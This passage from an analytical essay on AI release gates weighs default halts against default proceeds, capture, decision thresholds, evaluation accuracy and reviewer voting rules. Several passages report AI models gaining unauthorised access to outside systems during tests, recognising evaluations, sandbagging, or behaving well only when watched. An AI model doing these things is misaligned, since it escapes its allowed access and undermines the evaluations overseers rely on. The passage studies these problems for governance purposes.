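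Objectors face the same difficulty under a default proceed. The developer can always reply that the sample was too small, the laboratory task was unrealistic or the objector ignored some benefit. In *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), Thierer concedes that neither his side nor the advocates of precaution have a widely shared definition of technological harm. Without one, objectors can fail indefinitely to prove harm, just as developers can fail to prove safety.

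### The power to approve

People who can refuse permission can misuse that power. Established companies may persuade a regulator to adopt rules that suit them and burden their competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Officials may withhold approval to punish a company they dislike or to obtain concessions unrelated to safety. Even honest officials may keep extending their authority.

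AI regulation looks vulnerable to capture. Today's frontier developers can afford to produce a safety case, but the cost may keep small newcomers out of the market. A regulator would probably also have to recruit from the large companies or consult them when it writes the standard. Even without corruption, the standard could then favour procedures that those companies already follow.

Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* applies the worry about official power to a Hawaii bill that would make innovators show that their technology does no harm. More warned in 2006 that a global regulator could impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone. He preferred industry standards, published scorecards and investor pressure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) complains more generally that the instinct to legislate often goes further than is justified.

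One reply is to apply the gate only to the most capable models, which already cost so much to train that the added cost of a safety case would deter few newcomers. This works only if the capability threshold stays high, and an official who wants more power has a reason to lower it. It is also uncertain how much harm a default halt would do, because governments have little experience of approving frontier models and critics rely mainly on evidence from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

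Interests also shape the case against precaution. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, argue that some policymakers in the United States and Britain portray precaution as hostility to technology in order to advance a libertarian agenda. Proceeding by default leaves more power with the developer, who often controls the evidence and employs many of the people best placed to object. The power to object can also be abused, since if any company could delay a launch by filing an objection, rivals would have a reason to file one. The risk of capture is a strong argument for appeals, published reasons and limits on what an approver may consider, but a weaker argument for letting developers decide alone.

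### How an objection-based gate works

Under a default proceed, protection against a dangerous model depends on somebody objecting in time. The developer must first give notice of the release and let the reviewer see the evidence. The reviewer then needs time to examine it and must be able to object without fear of punishment. Finally, the developer has to answer the objection before releasing the model. If each of these five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five work only 59% of the time, so even a reviewer with perfect judgment would fail to stop about four dangerous models in ten.

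The developer's notice of a planned release has to reach someone who can act on it. It should describe what the model can do, who will be able to use it and when. If the notice omits that the model can now work unattended for days, the reviewer may spend the whole review period on the wrong risks. The developer also has to give fresh notice if it changes the model substantially, or the reviewer will be examining an outdated version.

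Access to evidence is harder to arrange, as OpenAI's embedded assessments show. The assessors, from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, investigate and report, which is only part of an objection-based gate. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

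By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Under a default proceed, a reviewer without a definitive finding can't stop a release, so restricting access helps the developer, whatever the reason. The same restriction would count against the release under a default halt. More generally, *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which drew on published studies and interviews with researchers, found that insufficient access to models frequently limits outside safety research.

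Reviewers who have access still need time to use it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on one set of tests, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that commits six people for four months. A 30-day waiting period would have given the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case only a third of the time they used. Shorter reviews can catch obvious faults but are likely to leave the difficult questions open, and under this default the model is released anyway.

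A reviewer may find a problem and still keep quiet. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that in October 2026 three former OpenAI safety researchers said the company had fired them for their warnings, which OpenAI denied. They had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported their claim that other safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who believe the researchers will be slower to object. A company that relies on objections therefore needs protections that its staff trust, such as a rule that the people responsible for a launch can't dismiss someone who opposed it.

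Outside reviewers have less to fear from dismissal, but they depend on the developer for access and for permission to publish. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the developer may release the model during that time, the public could learn of an assessor's objection only after the launch.

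A developer with no duty to answer a reviewer's objection can acknowledge it and launch the model anyway. But if an objection blocks the release for as long as the reviewer maintains it, every reviewer has a veto. To avoid both results, the gate's designer has to name someone to settle the dispute, set a deadline for the decision, and specify whether the model is released if the deadline passes without a decision.

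## How error costs and test accuracy determine the better default

When a deadline passes without a decision, whether to release the model depends on how likely it is to be dangerous, and on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, combines these into a rule for making that choice. The rule still works when a test result is missing, and it also determines how accurate a test must be before anyone should rely on it.

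### The release threshold

Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, that releasing a dangerous one causes a loss L, and that holding a model brings neither. If the model is dangerous with probability p, releasing it brings (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is better than holding it only if

p < B / (B + L).

Only the ratio of L to B matters, so we can set B to 1. If a false release is 9 times as bad as a false stop, the company should accept a probability of danger of up to 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%.

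B and L both measure the difference between releasing the model and holding it. B is small if customers already have a model that is nearly as good, and L is small if a rival already offers one that is just as dangerous. Counting the whole value of AI as B, or all the harm people do with AI as L, gives the wrong limit.

Doctors use the same calculation. *The threshold model revisited* describes it as finding the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. Similar reasoning can guide the choice of error rates for drug trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI models in terms of odds. The developer should deploy if the odds of danger, p / (1 − p), are no higher than the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of a dangerous release. Expressing the same limit as odds makes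 test results easier to handle, because each result multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

### A test with known error rates

Suppose that 2% of the models reaching a gate are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test flags 16 of the dangerous models and passes 4. It flags 196 of the safe models and passes 784. A model that passes has a 4 in 788 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.5%. A flagged model has a 16 in 212 chance, or about 7.5%, so even a flagged model is probably safe.

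What the company should do with each result depends on L:

| Test result | Probability of danger | If L = 20 (limit about 4.8%) | If L = 100 (limit about 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.5% | Release | Release |
| Missing | 2% | Release | Hold |
| Flag | 7.5% | Hold | Hold |

The company's decision differs between the two columns only when it has no result. In that case, a default proceed is right if L is 20 and a default halt is right if L is 100. The better default changes at L = 49, where the limit is exactly 2%. If only 1% of models were dangerous, it would change at L = 99.

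Now suppose the test catches only half of the dangerous models but still flags 20% of the safe ones. It passes 10 dangerous models and 784 safe ones, so a model that passes has about a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. This is above the limit at L = 100, so the company should hold the model even after a pass. To justify release, a pass has to roughly halve the odds of danger, from 1:49 to 1:100. A pass on this test cuts them only to five eighths of their starting value, compared with a quarter for the better test. With these numbers, a test that flags 20% of safe models has to catch at least 61% of dangerous ones for a pass to justify release.

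A default halt therefore gives no protection if the approver accepts a pass from a bad test. At L = 100, a company that released every model passed by the weaker test would gain 784 and lose 1,000 for every 1,000 models it tested, so it would do better to release none.

### What the test is worth

The value of a test is how much better the company does with it than without it. At L = 100, the company without a test holds every model and gains nothing. With the better test, it releases the 788 models that pass, gaining 784 from the safe ones and losing 400 from the 4 dangerous ones. The net gain of 384 is about 0.38 per model, so the company should be willing to give up at most 38% of the benefit of a safe release to test each one.

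At L = 20, the company without a test releases everything, gaining 980 and losing 400, which leaves 580. With the test it gains 784 and loses only 80, which leaves 704. The test is worth the difference of 124, or about 0.12 per model. It prevents 16 dangerous releases but also holds back 196 safe models.

The test is worth most, about 0.59 per model, at L = 49. Without a test, both defaults do equally well at that value, so the choice between them matters least there. For L below about 12, the company should release even a flagged model, and for L above 196 it should hold even a model that passes. The test is worth nothing in either case because no result would change the decision.

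Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives the equivalent limits for doctors. If a disease is unlikely enough, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is likely enough, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between these limits, and the range narrows if the test is risky or unreliable. In the AI example with L = 100, a free test can change the decision only if the probability of danger before the test is between about 0.25% and 3.8%.

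Reporting only a pass or a flag also leaves out information, because many tests produce a score. A company that fears a false release more can flag models at a lower score. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that doctors who treat a graded test as either positive or negative will test too little. The figures of 0.38 and 0.12 may likewise be too low if the company can adjust the test's cut-off.

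### When waiting pays

The analysis so far assumes that a missing test result never arrives, but often it will arrive if the company waits. Suppose L is 20, so that releasing the model now is worth 0.58 on average. Suppose also that the better test takes a month and that this delay reduces the benefit of a safe release by 5%. Waiting and then following the test result is worth about 0.66, so the company should wait, even though it would be right to release the model if no result were coming. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 16%.

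Economists developed this argument for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

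The OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why waiting can be valuable, using the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. If the government waits and the forest's value proves high, preserving it yields 320, compared with 140 from clearing it later. If its value proves low, preserving it yields only 60, while clearing it later still yields 140. Waiting lets the government choose the better option in each case, whereas clearing the forest now removes that choice. Economists call the value added by the chance to wait and learn "quasi-option value".

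The argument for a default halt applies only when the outcome is uncertain, nobody can undo the release, and the company can learn something by waiting. If a company could withdraw a model and repair all the harm, it would lose nothing by releasing the model first and testing it later. If nobody is running the missing test, a company that waits a month loses a month and learns nothing. A company with a default halt should therefore decide who will run the test as well as who may stop the release.

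Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not development goes ahead. If a model's faults appear only in use, as advocates of iterative deployment argue, the company learns nothing by holding it back. The case for waiting is also clearest when the choice is all or nothing. Economists have found that it holds less widely when someone can choose how far to go, as a company can if it is able to admit 1,000 users before admitting everyone.

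Delay can itself do irreversible harm. In the OECD's example of global warming, waiting to learn more avoids unrecoverable spending but allows further warming that can't be reversed. There is also little evidence on how much the value of waiting matters in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, uncertainty justified more conservation, but properly estimating the ordinary costs and benefits made considerably more difference.

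### Risk over many releases

If each release has an independent 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of 20 releases is dangerous is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If five companies make four releases each, each company has a risk of about 2% from its own models, while the public faces the full 9.5%. To keep the total below 1%, each release would need a risk below about 0.05%.

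This doesn't by itself show that the limit for a single release is too generous. If losses simply add up, so do benefits, and a series of releases that are each worth making is worth making as a whole. The limit has to fall if one disaster would also destroy the benefits of later releases, because L then includes those benefits. It also has to fall if a government caps total public risk, because companies then have to share that allowance.

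The 9.5% figure depends on the releases being independent, which is doubtful for models that companies build and test in similar ways. If a hidden flaw affected either all 20 models or none, the chance of any dangerous release would be only 0.5%, but the flaw would make all 20 dangerous.

### Why gates need a default

A perfect Bayesian, someone who assigns a probability to every possibility and updates it correctly on new evidence, would need no default. A missing result would leave the probability of danger at 2%, unless the reason it was missing was informative, as when a team is slow to report bad news. The Bayesian would compare the resulting probability with the limit to decide whether to halt or proceed.

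Companies usually have to write their rules before they know which models the rules will cover. Suppose half of the models at a gate have a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and the other half have a 3.5% chance. The average is 2%, so at L = 100 a single rule for models with missing test results should hold them all. Releasing the lower-risk half would have produced a net benefit of about 0.5 per model. Judging each model separately would recover that benefit but also give people who want to launch a model more room to argue that it belongs in the lower-risk half.

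Tests also take time and staff, and a few cause harm, so a company may reasonably reach the gate without having run one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. A company that considers only the staff time such tests take will run them with too little care.

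The person deciding may not bear all the losses. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers who test their own models have commercial incentives to deploy them. Suppose a dangerous release would cause society a loss of 100, but the company would bear only 10 of that and would receive the whole benefit of a safe release. The company would then release any model with less than about a 9% chance of being dangerous, including a flagged model, whose chance is 7.5%. An official may have the opposite bias. If the official takes the blame for the whole loss but gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit, they would hold any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, including one that passed. Outside approval protects against the company's bias, but a default halt makes the official's bias more harmful because the official can block a model by doing nothing.

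### How accurate AI tests are

The example used a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. The detection rate of a real AI test is rarely public. To measure it, testers must run the test on models they know have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Without that rate, nobody can work out how much a pass should reduce the probability of danger.

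Even a well-designed test may have too few prompts. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a delay. The regulator wants to tell a harmful model from one that misbehaves half as often, and initially considers the two equally likely. If the harmful model misbehaves once in 100 prompts, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure. If it misbehaves once in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, AdvBench, a widely used set of 520, would elicit no harmful answers 59% of the time.

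These figures assume that each prompt is an independent trial, but many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates and so provide less information. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 similar prompts in each group, the test provides only as much information as an independent test about 29% of its size. Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. A hypothetical team that could get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones would learn as much from one failed attempt as from about 4,400 ordinary prompts on a harm that occurs once in 1,000. But if the team succeeded equally often with both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence.

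Testers may also underestimate a model by giving it too few tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with much larger token budgets than benchmarks usually allow. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The gain was only about 0.3 points on a software benchmark and a medical one. In a separate set of cybersecurity tasks, all ten models tested were still improving near the limit of 50 million tokens.

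This problem, called incomplete elicitation, mainly increases false releases, because a dangerous model gets a score that looks safe. It may also slightly reduce false stops, since safe models get lower scores too. Even a modest drop in accuracy can seriously affect a gate. If a small budget reduced the example's detection rate from 80% to 60%, a pass would no longer justify release at L = 100.

Upper limits on ability are also harder to establish for more capable models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may well be right, but the test alone did not support it, and METR relied partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

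Another problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

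A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same when they stated that they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Without that assessment, the default had to determine whether deployment halted or proceeded.

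When a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, either error can become more common. It may behave well because someone is watching, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and both lead to false releases. But Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may cheat on an ability test by exploiting the fact that it is a test. A gate that uses those results without accounting for this will make more false stops.

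A test can also measure its task accurately and still be a poor guide to harm. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with or without language models, on tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

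The models may still have helped. Participants who had them got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The invented company with 40 volunteers had a range of 0.9 to 2.5 and a threshold of 2. Hong and colleagues had almost four times as many participants, but their result would also have been inconclusive at that threshold, partly because so few people completed the harder tasks. Earlier trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants. Anthropic has also had inconclusive results in biology.

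If benchmark scores overstate practical help, a gate based on them will produce too many false stops. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and a company that relied on its results to justify releasing a much stronger model could make a false release.

Scores can also depend on details that have little to do with danger, such as the test format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. Public benchmarks also barely cover some dangers. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found no questions about evading human oversight or self-replication in the public benchmarks it examined, and only five about autonomy. Companies also have private tests, but a gate that relied on those public benchmarks would have no result for some of the dangers with the largest possible losses.

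Tests based on real conversations avoid some of these problems but can still be badly wrong. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would present a browser calculation as a search 1.7 times in 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2. That 21-fold error is larger than the roughly tenfold worst case in OpenAI's summary of the research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that tests before release cannot anticipate every failure. Neither finding rules out good tests for common faults. But for rare and severe harms, passing a current test often lowers the probability of harm too little to justify release, so a company that wants to release needs safeguards or other evidence.

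### Disputes over the probability and the loss

People who agree on a test's accuracy can still disagree about whether to release a model if they start from different probabilities of danger. At L = 100, an optimist who starts at 0.5% would release the model without a test result, while a pessimist who starts at 10% would hold it. If the better test flagged the model, both would hold it. If the model passed, the pessimist's probability would still be 2.7%, so they would still disagree. A second pass would lower it to 0.7% and they would agree to release, but only if the second test did not tend to miss the same dangers as the first.

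Recent reviews of Anthropic's risk report show how such disagreements arise. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company and its reviewer can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether the company's rules require it to do more. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the company's argument using only its internal risk report. Reviewers who have seen less of the evidence than the company may reasonably estimate a different probability.

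Anthropic states several of its main claims in words, such as that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". A phrase like this can support a release only if the decision-maker knows what probability it stands for. Many people would call both 4% and 0.4% very unlikely, but at L = 100 the decision-maker should hold at 4% and release at 0.4%.

People can disagree even more widely about L, because nobody has experience of the worst outcomes. If a dangerous release would be a million times as bad as a false stop, the limit on the probability of danger is about one in a million. A model that starts with a 2% probability of being dangerous would have to pass eight independent tests, each as good as the better one in the example, to get below that limit. Only about 17% of safe models would pass all eight, so the gate would hold back the rest.

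If L has no upper bound, the limit falls to zero. The company could never release a model that had any chance of being dangerous, and no realistic test would reduce that chance to zero. But if the model might help prevent a catastrophe of unlimited size, the expected loss from holding it is also unlimited. The company then can't use the rule to choose between releasing the model and holding it, which is the paralysis Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle.

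When nobody can estimate the probabilities, some people would use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of releasing is a loss of L and the worst outcome of holding is zero, so maximin always favours holding, even after a pass, and the test is worthless. The answer can reverse if someone lists a worse outcome for holding, such as an epidemic that the model would have helped to stop. People using maximin therefore have to argue about which outcomes to include instead of how likely they are.

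Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) relate the precautionary principle to cases where people expect to learn more about the possible damage over time. On that view, someone who cannot yet estimate p has a reason to wait for evidence, but only as long as it keeps arriving.

Most advocates of a default halt state an acceptable level of risk, which implies a finite L and so avoids both unlimited losses and maximin. If 1 in 100,000 is the highest acceptable probability that a model is dangerous, then releasing a dangerous model must be about 100,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one. A critic who thinks the true ratio is closer to 1,000 should accept a probability of up to about 1 in 1,000.

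## How the burden of proof changes the evidence and the vote

Any estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous depends on someone having tested it, and the default affects whether anyone does. About 79% of all models pass the better test from the previous section. Suppose a company cares only about launching, and a flag stops the launch under either rule. Under a default halt, an untested model isn't launched, so testing raises the chance of a launch from zero to 79%. Under a default proceed, an untested model is launched, so testing lowers the chance from 100% to 79%, and the company would refuse the test even if it were free.

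Real developers have other reasons to test, since a harmful model can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. These reasons are weakest when the harm falls on third parties or nobody could trace it to the model. Anthropic has described a similar incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

A default halt rewards companies for producing reassuring evidence, whether or not it is accurate. If a dangerous model passes a test 20% of the time, a company that could run five independent versions of the test and show the approver only the best result would have a pass to show 67% of the time. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which people playing researchers could manipulate the choice of sample to win an evaluator's approval, and they always gained from being able to do so.

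In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus work out when an applicant who tests many claims should face a stricter standard on each. If the cost of research rises in proportion to the number of claims, the standard does not need to be stricter. If the whole cost is fixed, each extra test gives the applicant another chance to pass at no extra cost, so the regulator should tighten the standard to compensate. Automated AI tests are probably closer to the second case, because a developer that has built one test can often run a variant at little extra cost. An approver can respond by making the developer register every test and report every result, but a developer that never ran the tests is harder to deal with.

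### Who controls the research

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models approval as a game between a company that pays for research on its product and an evaluator who decides whether to approve it. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both sides see the results as they gradually arrive and update a shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. The company gives up if that probability falls too low to justify paying for more research. Both sides prefer an early payoff to a late one.

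An evaluator who had to decide immediately would apply the release threshold from the previous section. If a false release is 100 times as bad as a false stop (L = 100), the evaluator would need to be about 99% sure that the model is safe before releasing it.

Suppose the company can ask for approval only once and the evaluator must answer yes or no, an arrangement Henry and Ottaviani call informer authority. The company stops its research as soon as the probability reaches 99%, because it can already win approval and further results could only hurt its case. If the probability starts above the evaluator's limit, the company does no research at all. This happens at L = 20, where the limit is about 95% and the probability starts at 98%, the share of models in the example that are safe. A gate that requires approval can therefore produce no evidence if the approver would accept an untested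 model.

An evaluator who can delay a decision and ask for more research will do so until the probability that the product is good exceeds 99%, because the company pays for the research and the evaluator learns from it. But the company then expects a longer and more expensive process, so it gives up sooner after bad results, and the evaluator loses some good products.

The evaluator does better by announcing a standard beforehand and keeping to it. The best such standard is still above 99%, but it is more lenient than the one the evaluator would otherwise insist on. Relaxing that stricter standard slightly does the evaluator almost no harm, because it was already at the level that suited the evaluator best. The company then continues with research it would have abandoned, which benefits both sides. However, an evaluator that has good results will be tempted to ask for more evidence anyway.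 Critics of a default halt fear endless requests for evidence, which in this model are bad for the evaluator as well as the company.

The ranking of the arrangements is more contentious. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, a committed evaluator makes no errors, while a company with informer authority gets too many bad products approved. But if research is expensive enough, or delay matters enough, Henry and Ottaviani find informer authority is better for society. The evaluator sets too strict a standard because it ignores the company's research costs and gain from approval, and the company gives up too early.

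That result depends on counting the company's profit as part of society's gain. The evaluator never does worse by having the power to ask for more evidence, and does better still by committing to a standard. Someone who thinks a gate should protect the public and gives little weight to the developer's profit should therefore prefer a committed evaluator, however costly the research is. The model also assumes that results are truthful and that the evaluator can see them, or at least see how long the research lasted. These assumptions may not hold when a developer runs its own tests in private.

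### Standards that deter weak applicants

Henry and Ottaviani's two sides start equally uncertain about the product, but a company often knows more than its regulator. When it does, the standard of proof also affects who applies. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a drug company can pay $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the trial is just as accurate. Cutting the chance of a false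 approval to 0.5% would make it unprofitable again to apply with a drug known to be ineffective.

In general, the chance of a false approval should be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) showed that a regulator that commits to this limit screens out every applicant it would want to refuse. For an average Phase III drug trial, the large, late-stage kind that precedes approval, Tetenov put the limit at around 15%, which is looser than the usual 5%.

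Very profitable drugs need a much stricter standard. Bates and colleagues assumed trial costs of $50 million and simplified versions of American drug rules. If approval requires two successful trials, a placebo has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing, so testing one loses money on average when approval is worth $10 billion but makes money when it is worth $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, as in their loosest version of accelerated approval, a placebo would earn $444 million on average when approval is worth $10 billion. They also prove that a regulator that doesn't know how many bad applicants there are can protect itself against the worst case only by making bad applications unprofitable.

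*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also finds that when applicants choose how much evidence to collect, a looser threshold can sometimes make those who do apply less likely to pass.

The deterrent is probably weak for AI models. If an evaluation costs $10 million and a launch is worth $1 billion, the evaluation would have to pass fewer than 1% of dangerous models to deter a company from knowingly submitting one. The test in the example passes 20%. The hundreds of millions a developer may have spent on training don't add to the deterrent, because the developer can't recover that money by not applying. Deterrence also works only on a company that knows its model is dangerous, and a developer may be as uncertain as the reviewer. But a default proceed removes even this weak deterrent, because a company with a bad model can launch without paying for a test or risking failure.

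### How many reviewers should have to agree

Most gates involve more than one reviewer. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining fallible judgments. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several units can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

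Suppose five independent reviewers each detect danger in 70% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. The share of models that pass depends on how many of the five have to approve:

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| Three | 16% | 99% |
| Four | 3.1% | 92% |
| Five | 0.24% | 59% |

If 2% of models are dangerous, as before, a simple majority is best for L up to 27, and requiring four approvals is best from 27 to about 570. Above that, a single reviewer should be able to block deployment, and above about 12,000 even five approvals aren't enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this question for committees in general and includes the cost of paying more people to evaluate each project.

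The unilateralist's curse is the same problem among people who can each act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several well-meaning people who each estimate the value of an initiative, with random and independent errors, and go ahead if their estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone. If the initiative's true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero, a single person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of five would do so 58% of the time.

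A veto creates the opposite risk, that a good initiative will be blocked. If any of the five can block an initiative that is beneficial by the same amount, at least one of them will do so 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They suggest that people in this position share their information, hold a majority vote, or discount their own judgment. Someone about to act alone should ask what the initiative is worth given that everyone else, with equally good information, decided the other way.

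This is good advice for a reviewer who has read the same report as four colleagues and feels uneasier about it, but not for one who has found a working method of getting pathogen instructions out of the model. The second reviewer has evidence the others lack, and a vote taken before they have examined it would ignore it. So there is a case for letting one reviewer stop a release until the others have examined the evidence, and a much weaker case for letting that reviewer stop it permanently if they then disagree.

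The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lone dissenters have often been right. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His decision was closer to vetoing an action than to recklessly starting one. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the majority might not have improved history overall, though they suspect that people tend to remember the dissenters who turned out well, and neither side has counted the cases.

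### When a reviewer says nothing

"Everyone must approve" and "any objection blocks" give the same result when every reviewer answers, because a reviewer who doesn't approve has objected. Both rules then let through 0.24% of dangerous models and 59% of safe ones. If a reviewer doesn't answer, the objection rule counts the silence as consent, while the approval rule counts it as refusal.

Suppose each of the five reviewers answers only 60% of the time. Under the objection rule, the chance that a given reviewer blocks a dangerous model falls from 70% to 42%, so the model gets past all five with probability 0.58^5, or 6.6%. Under the approval rule, the model passes only if every reviewer answers and misses the danger. Each reviewer does so 18% of the time, so the probability that all five do is 0.18^5, or about 0.02%.

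| | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All answer, either rule | 0.24% | 59% |
| 60% answer, objection rule | 6.6% | 73% |
| 60% answer, approval rule | 0.02% | 4.6% |

The approval rule looks far safer mostly because it holds nearly every model. With these numbers, it is the better rule only if L is above about 515. Below that, the loss from blocking safe models outweighs the benefit of stopping dangerous ones.

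However, a launch team that needs five approvals will follow up with reviewers who haven't responded, so the response rate is unlikely to be the same under both rules. If following up raised the response rate to 95%, the approval rule would pass 46% of safe models and 0.19% of dangerous ones. It would then perform better than an objection rule with a 60% response rate for any L above about 210.

Reviewers may also be most likely to stay silent about the most troubling models, because they are afraid to object or because each leaves it to someone else. If they answered only 40% of the time when a model was dangerous, the model would pass under the objection rule 19% of the time.

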